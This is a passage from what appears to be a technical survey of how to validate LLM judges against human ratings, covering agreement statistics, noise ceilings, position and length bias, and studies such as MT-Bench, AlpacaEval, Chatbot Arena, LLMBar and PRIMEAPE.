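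A sample of 100 pairs is also small. The interval for accuracy runs from 71% to 87%. Dividing the same margin by $1 - p_e$, a common approximation, gives an interval for kappa of about 0 to 0.55, so the data barely rule out a judge that is no better than chance.

The table also shows that the judge agrees with the person in 72 of the 80 cases (90%) where the person prefers X, but in only 7 of the 20 (35%) where the person prefers Y. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from the National University of Singapore, found a wider gap. Fourteen models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. They recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If nine in ten pieces of feedback were correct, a judge with those two rates would be 89% accurate while passing three-quarters of the incorrect feedback. Reporting the two rates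 separately makes this weakness visible.

Kappa can also make a judge look worse than it is. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked at 26 MT-Bench comparisons of GPT-3.5 with Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on which every human rater had agreed. GPT-3.5 won 92% of them, and GPT-4, as the judge, matched the human verdict on 85%. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two raters, was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Randolph's kappa, which assumes that a guesser picks each option equally often, was 0.77 on the same verdicts. Randolph's kappa is more useful here for deciding which model is better, since GPT-4 named the right winner overall. The low alpha reflects the lack of evidence that GPT-4 could spot the few cases in which GPT-3.5 didn't win, and with so few of those, neither number is precise.

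### Correlation and the noise ceiling

Researchers usually compare a pointwise judge's scores with human ones by correlation. With $h_i$ and $j_i$ now standing for scores, and $\bar h$ and $\bar j$ for their averages, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(j_i - \bar j)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (j_i - \bar j)^2}}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is the same formula applied to ranks instead of scores, with tied items sharing the average of their ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ compares the items two at a time. $C$ is the number of pairs of items that the human and the judge put in the same order, and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. The version that allows for ties is

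$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n_0 - T_h)(n_0 - T_j)}}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

where $T_h$ and $T_j$ count the pairs tied in the human's scores and in the judge's.

Suppose a person gives five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Pearson's $r$ is 0.94, Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.95 and Kendall's $\tau_b$ is 0.89, although only one of the five scores matches and the judge scores 1.2 points too high on average. The high scores are harmless if they serve only to rank responses, but they would be a serious problem in a system that shows users anything rated 4 or higher, because the judge would pass four responses and the person only two.

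Elangovan and colleagues show how much measured agreement can depend on the choice of statistic. On SummEval, where three experts rated each of 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5, one GPT-4-based judge had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 for relevance and a Spearman correlation of 0.53. Alpha penalizes a judge for using the scale differently from people, and Spearman's $\rho$ largely doesn't. Rank correlations also have a weakness here, because 1,600 summaries on a five-point scale produce many ties. One way to reduce the ties is to average the scores a judge might give, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the most likely score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average did better in every setting they tried.

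A correlation of 0.57 can be poor or quite good, depending on how noisy the human ratings are. The standard model treats each rating as a true score plus a random error. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores. For a single rater, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items estimates this share, $R_1$. Averaging $k$ raters cancels some of the error, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

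$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

Even a judge that knew the true scores would not correlate perfectly with noisy ratings. It would reach $\sqrt{R_k}$, which is the noise ceiling.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, works this out for SummEval. For coherence, $R_1$ is 0.559, so for the average of three experts

$$R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.559}{1 + 2 \times 0.559} = 0.792, \qquad \sqrt{R_3} = 0.890$$

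The judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached 0.568, or 64% of the ceiling.

The ceiling also explains why a judge can appear to outperform people. Two experts correlate with each other at 0.56, but a judge that gave the true scores would correlate with either expert at $\sqrt{0.559} = 0.75$. A judge can therefore agree with an expert more closely than a second expert does simply because its scores are less noisy than the second expert's.

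The formula assumes that the raters err independently. SummEval's experts could see one another's first-round scores when they rated a second time, so they probably share some errors, and the true ceiling is likely to be lower than 0.890. A high ceiling also does not mean that the panel rated the right thing. SummEval's crowdworkers agreed well among themselves, but Narayanan found their ratings almost unrelated to the experts' and to the judge's.

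Reliability and correlation also depend on which responses are sampled. Zhu demonstrates this with KR-20, a reliability coefficient for yes-or-no verdicts. It was 0.522 for Claude Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors, so it is almost useless for assessing the judge. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were about equally good to 0.68 when their quality varied widely. Similarly, a judge's verdicts will correlate better with human ratings on responses from a mixture of strong and weak models than on responses from five leading models, and developers usually care about the second comparison.

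### Measuring position bias and repeatability

Running a judge in both orders gives two measures of position bias. Let $f_1$ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first response in both orders, and $f_2$ the share on which it picks the second response in both. If the judge never calls a tie, then

$$\text{flip rate} = f_1 + f_2, \qquad \text{net position bias} = \big|P(\text{first wins}) - 0.5\big| = \frac{|f_1 - f_2|}{2}$$

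The flip rate is the share of pairs on which swapping the order of the responses changes the winner. The net bias measures whether those changes favour one position. A judge that favoured whichever response came first on half of the close pairs, and whichever came second on the other half, would have a high flip rate but no net bias.

A judge may change its verdict when it reads the same prompt again, so not all flips are caused by position. Test-retest reliability measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are over several identical runs. The results depend on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites work in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports low agreement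 between repeated runs on three tasks, including MT-Bench.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest study of these measures so far. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, run at temperature 0 with built-in reasoning suppressed where possible. They used 2,391 comparisons with expert preferences from MT-Bench, 350 items from JudgeBench on which one response is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse response from RewardBench.

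On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its exact-match agreement with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.51, although it agreed with people 85% of the time. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that probably accounts for less than half of it. With two options, each chosen half the time, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, only 15 points lower.

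The rest of the gap between exact match and kappa most likely comes from ties. Exact match leaves out pairs that people called a tie, whereas kappa seems to include them. Suppose people call 20 pairs in 100 a tie and split the other 80 evenly between the first and second response, and a judge never calls a tie but agrees with people on 68 of the 80. Its exact match is 68/80, or 85%. With "tie" as a third label, observed agreement is 68%, chance agreement is 40% and kappa is 0.47. The gap is 38 points, almost exactly the average that Norman and colleagues found. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the average gap was only about 10 points. A headline such as "85% agreement with humans" can therefore leave out every pair that the judge should have called a tie.

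The judges' rankings moved by up to 14 places between benchmarks (15 according to one of the paper's tables). Llama 3.3 70B fell furthest, from fifth on MT-Bench to near the bottom on JudgeBench. Its fifth place may have meant little, because the judges ranked fifth to fifteenth on MT-Bench are within three points of kappa of one another. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the sample size implies a margin of roughly three points on each score. The fall itself is too large to be noise, since Llama's kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6's was 0.88. JudgeBench tests whether judges can identify the correct answer, while MT-Bench tests whether they pick the answer people prefer, so a judge can do well on one and badly on the other.

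Repeatability was a poor guide to position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992, but swapping the order of the responses changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs, and its net position bias of 0.192 was also the highest in the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a net bias of 0.125. A judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) accordingly treats a judge's consistency and its alignment with people as separate dimensions.

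MiniMax M2.7's flip rate was 18%, nearly the same as Qwen's, but its net bias was only 0.02 and its test-retest reliability was lower, at 0.888. Many of its flips were presumably random, so averaging over more runs would remove them, but it wouldn't remove Qwen's. The exact net bias values need some caution, because Qwen's is slightly higher than its flip rate, and without ties net bias can't exceed half the flip rate. The two figures must come from different counts, perhaps because they treat ties differently.

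Position matters less than it used to. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies with flip rates of 25% to 50%, while their own study found averages of 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Length also appears to matter less. The correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This evidence is limited, because a correlation can't separate a preference for length from a preference for better answers that happen to be long.

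### Individual responses and whole models

System-level agreement can be high even when instance-level agreement, on individual responses or pairs, is poor. Suppose a judge is right about each pair with probability $a$, and its errors are random. A model that truly beats the baseline with probability $w$ will have an observed win rate of

$$w' = a\,w + (1-a)(1-w) = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,w$$

A judge that is right 65% of the time turns a true win rate of 60% into 0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 53%, and a true win rate of 40% into 47%. The better model still comes out ahead, as it would for any accuracy $a$ above one half. With enough pairs, this judge would rank any number of models perfectly, even though its instance-level kappa on the better model's pairs is about 0.29, barely higher than that of the judge in the table above.

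The judge's errors shrink the measured differences between models. Here a gap of 20 points becomes 6, which raises the number of comparisons per model needed for statistical significance from about 46 with perfect verdicts to about 530. Judge verdicts are often cheap enough to make the extra comparisons worthwhile.

This works only if the errors are random. Suppose the judge favours the style of the weaker model, which should win 40% of its comparisons. The judge recognises 80% of that model's real wins, but also awards it 45% of the comparisons it should have lost. The judge is still right in 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.55 = 65% of cases, as before. But the weaker model's observed win rate is 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 59%, higher than the better model's 53%. More data would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Instance-level accuracy alone can't distinguish these two judges, which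 is why the self-preference described in the previous section is more worrying than an equal number of random mistakes.

Win rates and agreement on individual pairs can rank two judges differently. In Elangovan and colleagues' figures for 38 MT-Bench pairs, GPT-4's win rate over GPT-3.5 was 53% when people judged, 74% when GPT-4 judged, and 45% when Claude 3 Sonnet judged. Claude came much closer to the human win rate, but GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on more of the individual pairs, 61% against 50%. Thirty-eight pairs are too few to settle which judge is better.

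Which level matters depends on the use. System-level agreement matters for a leaderboard, which has to rank models correctly. A developer who uses a judge to pick the best of several responses needs it to assess each one correctly, so random errors also do harm. System-level figures are also less precise than they seem. A study with thousands of responses from ten models has only ten points for calculating the correlation between rankings, and a few very weak models are enough to make it high.

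### When more than one rating is defensible

All these statistics take the human label as given, although the label depends partly on how the evaluator asked the question. Many studies make each rater choose one option, even when the rater would accept more than one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this forced choice and compares it with what it calls a response set, where raters tick every option they find reasonable.

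Imagine two panels of ten people who must say whether a response is helpful, yes or no. In one panel, five people are sure that it is and five are sure that it isn't. In the other, all ten think either answer is defensible, and five happen to tick "yes". The recorded labels are identical. Yet if the raters could tick both options, five people in one panel would accept "yes" and all ten would in the other. In general, if a share $o$ of raters choose "yes", and a share $\beta$ of those who choose "no" would also have accepted "yes", the share who accept "yes" is

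$$o + \beta(1 - o)$$

Forced-choice data contain $o$ but not $\beta$, so infinitely many sets of opinions fit the same labels.

Forced-choice agreement distorts validation when judges and people answer differently in cases of doubt. A judge might rate "yes" and "no" as equally defensible for exactly the same responses as people do, but always answer "no" when in doubt, while people answer "yes". Its agreement score would then fall because of how it settles doubt, and it could rank below a judge that is worse at identifying which answers are defensible. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice and response-set measures are guaranteed to rank judges in the same order only under a strong condition that seldom holds in practice.

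Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks by asking each judge for both a forced-choice answer and a response set, ten times per item. For the fluency of summaries, $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 depending on the judge. In one comparison on that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked best on a standard agreement measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers nine commercial models and reports that the usual methods chose judges up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. However, the datasets held only forced-choice human labels, so the researchers tried a range of hypothetical values for the human $\beta$. The 31% is therefore the highest figure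 from a set of scenarios and does not measure how badly existing studies have gone wrong.

The easiest remedy is to add a "tie" or "maybe" option and tell raters when to use it. Where that isn't possible, researchers can collect response sets, in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable. For data that already exist, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings on just 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

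### Certain and uncertain items

Elangovan and colleagues identify another problem, which arises from averaging over items that people find easy and items that divide them. Their clearest example is MNLI, a dataset in which five people say whether one sentence follows from another. Over the whole set, people agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.70, and Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with the human majority at 0.72, so the judge looks as good as a person. Splitting the items by how far the five people agreed changes the picture:

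| Share of people who chose the majority label | Share of items | Human with human | Judge with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less than 80% | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other only on items where people disagree. Elangovan and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a simulated judge that chose labels at random. When two people label an item differently, their agreement on it is zero, so even a random label agrees with them at least as much as they agree with each other.

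The table exaggerates the judge's weakness on the easy items, because these were chosen for unanimous human agreement and the human figure is therefore always 1.00. The judge still contradicted all five people on about one in nine of these items, matching their verdict on 89%. Those are probably real errors, and the overall comparison of 0.72 with 0.70 doesn't show them. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement separately for each level of human certainty. They also note that kappa and similar measures assume interchangeable raters who make random mistakes, whereas a judge tends to repeat the same ones.

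However, disagreement among human raters does not reliably predict which texts will be hard for an LLM judge to rate. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared 17 judges with SummEval's human raters in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using a statistical model that allows for strict and lenient raters. The judges' estimates of quality correlated with the human ones at 0.37. The study also measured how far each summary's ratings strayed from the model's predictions, as a sign of how hard the summary was to judge. On that measure, the correlation between judges and people was only 0.15. With only the expert raters and the larger judges included, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was below 0.1 for difficulty.

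Cong and colleagues classed 75% of the ratings for factual consistency as hard for the judges and 51% as hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the judges and 57% for people. Features of the article and the summary, such as their length and the number of digits, partly predicted which cases were easy for people but hard for the judges. Cong and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a human reviewer.

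## Correlation studies: how well judges without references match people

Most of the evidence for reference-free judging comes from studies in which a judge rates responses that people have already rated, and researchers report how well the two sets of ratings agree. These studies are inexpensive to run, but their results depend heavily on which responses and raters they use.

### MT-Bench and GPT-4 in 2023

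The best-known figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Six models answered the MT-Bench questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. On the first turn of each conversation, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties lowers these figures to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options.

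Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its two verdicts conflicted. The 85% excludes these pairs and so covers only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the voters agreed on only about a third of the other 484. The comparison with people is also uneven, because human voters judged each pair once, so their unreliable verdicts were not filtered out in the same way.

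Many of the remaining pairs were easy to judge because the six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no instruction tuning. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. A developer choosing between two good models in 2023 should have expected agreement closer to 70%.

Zheng and colleagues also showed GPT-4's explanations to voters who had disagreed with it. The voters called its judgement reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have covered things the voters had missed, or may just have been persuasive.

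### AlpacaEval and the correlation of 0.98

AlpacaEval's developers got its best-known figure by comparing its ranking of whole models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between anonymous models.

The original AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favoured long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by asking models to be brief or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so its normal win rate was 50% by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when they asked it for concise answers and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

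To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, it predicts

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The $\theta$ terms stand for the models' overall strength. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi_m$ is the weight that length carries for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other.

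Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts.

The correction also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, but a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement could be due to chance. Even at 0.98, a model's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about two places (the root mean square is 2.2), compared with nearly four at 0.94. A correlation of 0.98 is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to order models that rank close together.

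The uncorrected benchmark's ranking had a 0.94 correlation with the Arena's, yet adding one sentence to the prompt could raise a model's win rate by 14 points. Both can be true because a correlation describes only how a particular set of models happened to behave. If the better models in the set also tended to write more, a judge that rewarded length would rank them roughly correctly. A high correlation is a reason to trust the judge on more responses of the same kind. It doesn't show whether the judge rewards quality or something that usually accompanies quality, so it can't be used to predict what will happen once developers start optimizing for the score.

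### Chatbot Arena as a yardstick

Chatbot Arena is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. It combines the votes using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that estimates each model's strength from which opponents it beat. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes two advantages of this design: a model's reputation can't influence a blind vote, and a large public judges the same fixed model versions over many months.

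Dubois and colleagues called the Arena a "silver standard" because its voters might attend more to surface features than to facts. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) summarises later research that supports this worry, finding that voters reward answers that seem helpful and that their votes only weakly constrain factual accuracy, honesty and safety. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the voters are also self-selected, since they choose both to use the site and to vote. Like judges without references, they usually have no reference answer, so a judge that matches them closely may be missing the same errors.

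In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 and found problems with how the Arena was run. Some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 versions were equally good, random variation in the votes would put the highest score about two standard errors above their true level, on average.

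The Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received under 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard draws its prompts from the Arena and uses an LLM judge, so tuning a model to the Arena can raise its position on both leaderboards. Agreement between the two won't reveal that tuning.

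Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and began the investigation after noticing that the site rarely showed one of the company's models. They therefore have a stake in the outcome, although much of the evidence comes from public data. If the Arena favoured large companies' closed models, a judge that also favoured them would match its rankings better. Length control moved closed models up AlpacaEval's ranking, so a shared bias could explain part of its better match with the Arena. We can't tell from the published correlations how much of the improvement came from such a bias and how much from a better match with people's preferences.

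The top of the ranking is also fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough. This is a worst case, and the two models that swapped places were both previews of GPT-4 Turbo. In a similar dataset judged by LLMs instead of people, it took 9 of 49,938. MT-Bench was more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

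### How LLMBar separates following instructions from polish

Low agreement on ordinary pairs is hard to interpret because either the judge or the human label may be wrong. To reduce this ambiguity, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a test set of 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The researchers checked every pair and rewrote or discarded those without a clear winner. Expert annotators agreed with each other on 94% of a sample.

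The 100 pairs in the Natural set come from existing collections of human preferences. The other 319 form the Adversarial set, in which the wrong response is designed to look better than the right one. The largest group, with 134 pairs, works as follows:

1. Take an instruction, and find another in the same dataset that is similar but asks for something different.
2. Have a weak model answer the original instruction.
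3. Take a stronger writer's answer to the similar instruction.
4. Present both as answers to the original instruction.

For the road-salt question, the second answer might describe fluently and accurately how trucks spread the salt, but not explain why people use it. GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction for another 92 pairs. For 47 more, it wrote a deliberately unhelpful answer that looked good. The researchers constructed the last 46 pairs by hand.

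Before the final manual check, Zeng and colleagues ran four judges built on ChatGPT over each candidate pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. The Adversarial set measures whether a judge prefers the output that follows the instruction over a more polished one, on pairs that a 2023 model often misjudged. An accuracy of 80% on it doesn't mean that the judge makes mistakes on a fifth of everyday requests. The filter also ensured that judges similar to ChatGPT would do badly.

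### ReIFE: many judges on the same pairs

Liu and colleagues tested judges on both parts of LLMBar, on 200 pairs from MT-Bench and on 411 pairs from InstruSum. They first tried 38 general-purpose models with a simple prompt that asks directly for the better response, then combined 25 open models with 15 protocols. The table shows percentage accuracy with the simple prompt. Guessing would give 50%.

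| Judge | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 97.5 | 84.5 | 79.8 | 81.3 |
| o1-mini | 92.5 | 88.6 | 79.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.0 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90.5 | 67.7 | 82.5 | 74.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.5 | 36.4 | 72.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.0 | 32.4 | 72.2 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 42.5 | 44.8 | 54.5 | 56.6 |

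MT-Bench hardly distinguishes the top four judges. Its human annotators agreed with each other only 81% of the time, and with 200 pairs the margin of error is about 5 points. On the adversarial pairs, the same four judges differ by up to 21 points.

A moderately capable judge can be more misleading than one that guesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored far below chance on the adversarial pairs, largely because it belongs to the ChatGPT family that Zeng and colleagues used as a filter when selecting them. Llama 2 70B played no part in the filtering but did even worse, which suggests that it also favoured polished answers over correct ones. Gemma 2B was closer to chance, presumably because it could recognise neither polish nor a correct answer.

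Training a model to judge can make the problem worse or better. Prometheus 2, a later version of the Prometheus grading model, scored 37.3% on the adversarial pairs, while the model it was built from scored 58.9%. OffsetBias, a judge trained from Llama 3 8B, scored 79.9%, up from 43.6% for the original model.

Liu and colleagues also tried the prompts from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, a similar benchmark. The first five columns of figures are for GPT-4o, and the last is the average over the 25 open models.

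| Prompt | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | GPT-4o average | Open-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97.5 | 84.5 | 79.8 | 81.3 | 85.7 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 94.5 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 75.4 | 83.0 | 64.8 |
| WildBench | 95.5 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 73.7 | 82.2 | 64.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 94.0 | 70.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 | 81.1 | 59.4 |

All three benchmark prompts did worse on average than the simple one. The simple prompt had an advantage on LLMBar, because Zeng and colleagues wrote both. It includes rules such as prioritizing honest execution of the instruction, and in their own tests these rules raised GPT-4's accuracy on adversarial examples from 73.1% to 80.8%. This advantage can't explain the whole gap, since the benchmark prompts also scored 5 to 8 points lower on InstruSum.

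The order reverses on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o did better with all three benchmark prompts. The open models show the same trade-off with one of the 15 protocols, which has the judge assess several aspects of quality separately before deciding. Their average with this protocol was the highest on MT-Bench, at 72.5%, and nearly the lowest on the adversarial pairs, at 42.3%. Perhaps detailed prompts make a judge focus more on qualities that people enjoy in a response and less on whether it did what the user asked.

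Developers validated these benchmarks by comparing their model rankings with the Arena's. A judge prompt can produce rankings that closely match the Arena's and still be a poor choice for individual verdicts.

### Newer judges

Small judges still do poorly on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. *VERA* (2026) trained judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which reached 65% and 70% on these pairs. The best competing training methods in the paper reached 60% and 57%. GPT-4 with a bare prompt scored 73.1% in 2023. The comparison doesn't include any current frontier model.

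Recent judges match people very closely when the question is narrow. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the sentiment and toxicity of single sentences from 1 to 7. At least ten people had also rated each sentence. A judge's average score differed from the human average by 0.11 points, and for sentiment Krippendorff's alpha between judges and the human average was 0.96. On individual sentences, the typical error for sentiment was 0.37 points.

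The judges also did worse on toxicity, on which people agreed less, and their results depended more on the prompt. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Neither task involves following instructions, so these results show what judges can do when the criterion is clear and the text is short.

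The most detailed recent evidence on open-ended instructions comes from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). They collected human verdicts on the relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality of 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The twelve judges include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which are 2025 models and no longer the best available.

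Of the twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human verdict most often, 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common human label for each language and criterion would have matched 66.0% of the time, more often than any of the other eleven judges. This is because the judges often picked a winner when people saw no difference, and people saw no difference in safety in 94.6% of pairs and in truthfulness in 72.4%.

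Overall quality is a fairer test, since only 13.8% of those verdicts were ties. Mikhailov and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies wins for the first response, wins for the second, and ties. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 51.0 out of 100, compared with 22.9 for always giving the most common label, so the judges clearly picked up some of people's preferences. It is unknown how much better they could have done, because each pair had only one annotator, with a second person reviewing the work, and so there is no figure for agreement between people to serve as a noise ceiling.

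Length remains a confounder. People chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons and the judges in 64.9%. A program that always chose the longer response would agree with people about 60% of the time. For overall quality, the gap between judges and people disappeared when the responses were of similar length, and grew to 9 points when one was at least twice as long as the other.

Mikhailov and colleagues also tested whether a judge's explanation helps reveal its mistakes. Readers saw explanations without the instruction or the responses, and had to say which verdict each one supported. When the judge had disagreed with the human label, readers chose the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the human one 2%. The explanations for wrong verdicts were coherent, so the voters who changed their minds in 2023 are weaker evidence that GPT-4 was right.

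### Which people?

A judge's agreement with people depends on which people it is compared with. Narayanan compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with SummEval's two panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the judge's scores and each panel's average rating.

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with experts | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
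| Judge with crowdworkers | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Experts with crowdworkers | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One crowdworker with the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

The judge would seem fairly good to someone who had only the expert ratings, but useless to someone who had only the crowd ratings.

Noise in the crowd ratings can't explain this, because the reliability of their average was 0.82 to 0.83, which puts the noise ceiling at about 0.91. A weak judge can't explain it either, since the experts predicted the crowd ratings no better than the judge did. When Narayanan repeated the test with six models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

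Narayanan ruled out two other explanations: that crowdworkers rated their general impression of each summary instead of rating the four qualities separately, and that they rewarded length. Their overall ratings correlated with the experts' overall ratings at only 0.07, and their ratings barely correlated with length.

Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 articles, so one can calculate how much of the variation in ratings depends on the system and how much on the article. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the expert ratings, but only about 1% in the crowd ratings, which is what chance would produce. The crowd ratings are therefore no use for choosing between summarisation systems. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd ratings, so the crowdworkers may have been responding partly to the news story.

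The cause of the split is unknown. Both panels had the same instructions, but only the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's scores. The study covers one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt, and summarising news is only a small part of instruction following. Narayanan checked 13 resources for validating judges and found that few publish separate ratings of the same items by two identifiable groups, so the test is hard to repeat.

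Some evidence suggests that panels don't always diverge like this. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 matched 85% of the graduate students' untied votes on MT-Bench and 87% of the public's on Chatbot Arena. But the two groups voted on different questions and different sets of models, so these figures don't show that they would have agreed about the same answers.

### When judges agree with each other more than with people

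Evaluators sometimes treat a judge's consistency, or agreement among several judges, as a sign of accuracy. Three studies from 2026 suggest that they shouldn't.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small judge models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 300 responses on a scale from 0 to 100. Each judge model scored every response three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen for 92.3%. Yet the correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. The two models correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.531.

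A short calculation shows how unusual that last figure is. If the only thing two judges have in common is what each shares with the human scores, and the human average has almost no noise, the correlation between them should be the product of their correlations with people:

$$r_{12} = r_{1h}\, r_{2h} = 0.275 \times 0.340 = 0.09$$

The observed value is nearly six times as high. The judges must have been responding to something in the text that the human raters didn't reward. Length doesn't explain this, because neither judge's scores were strongly related to it.

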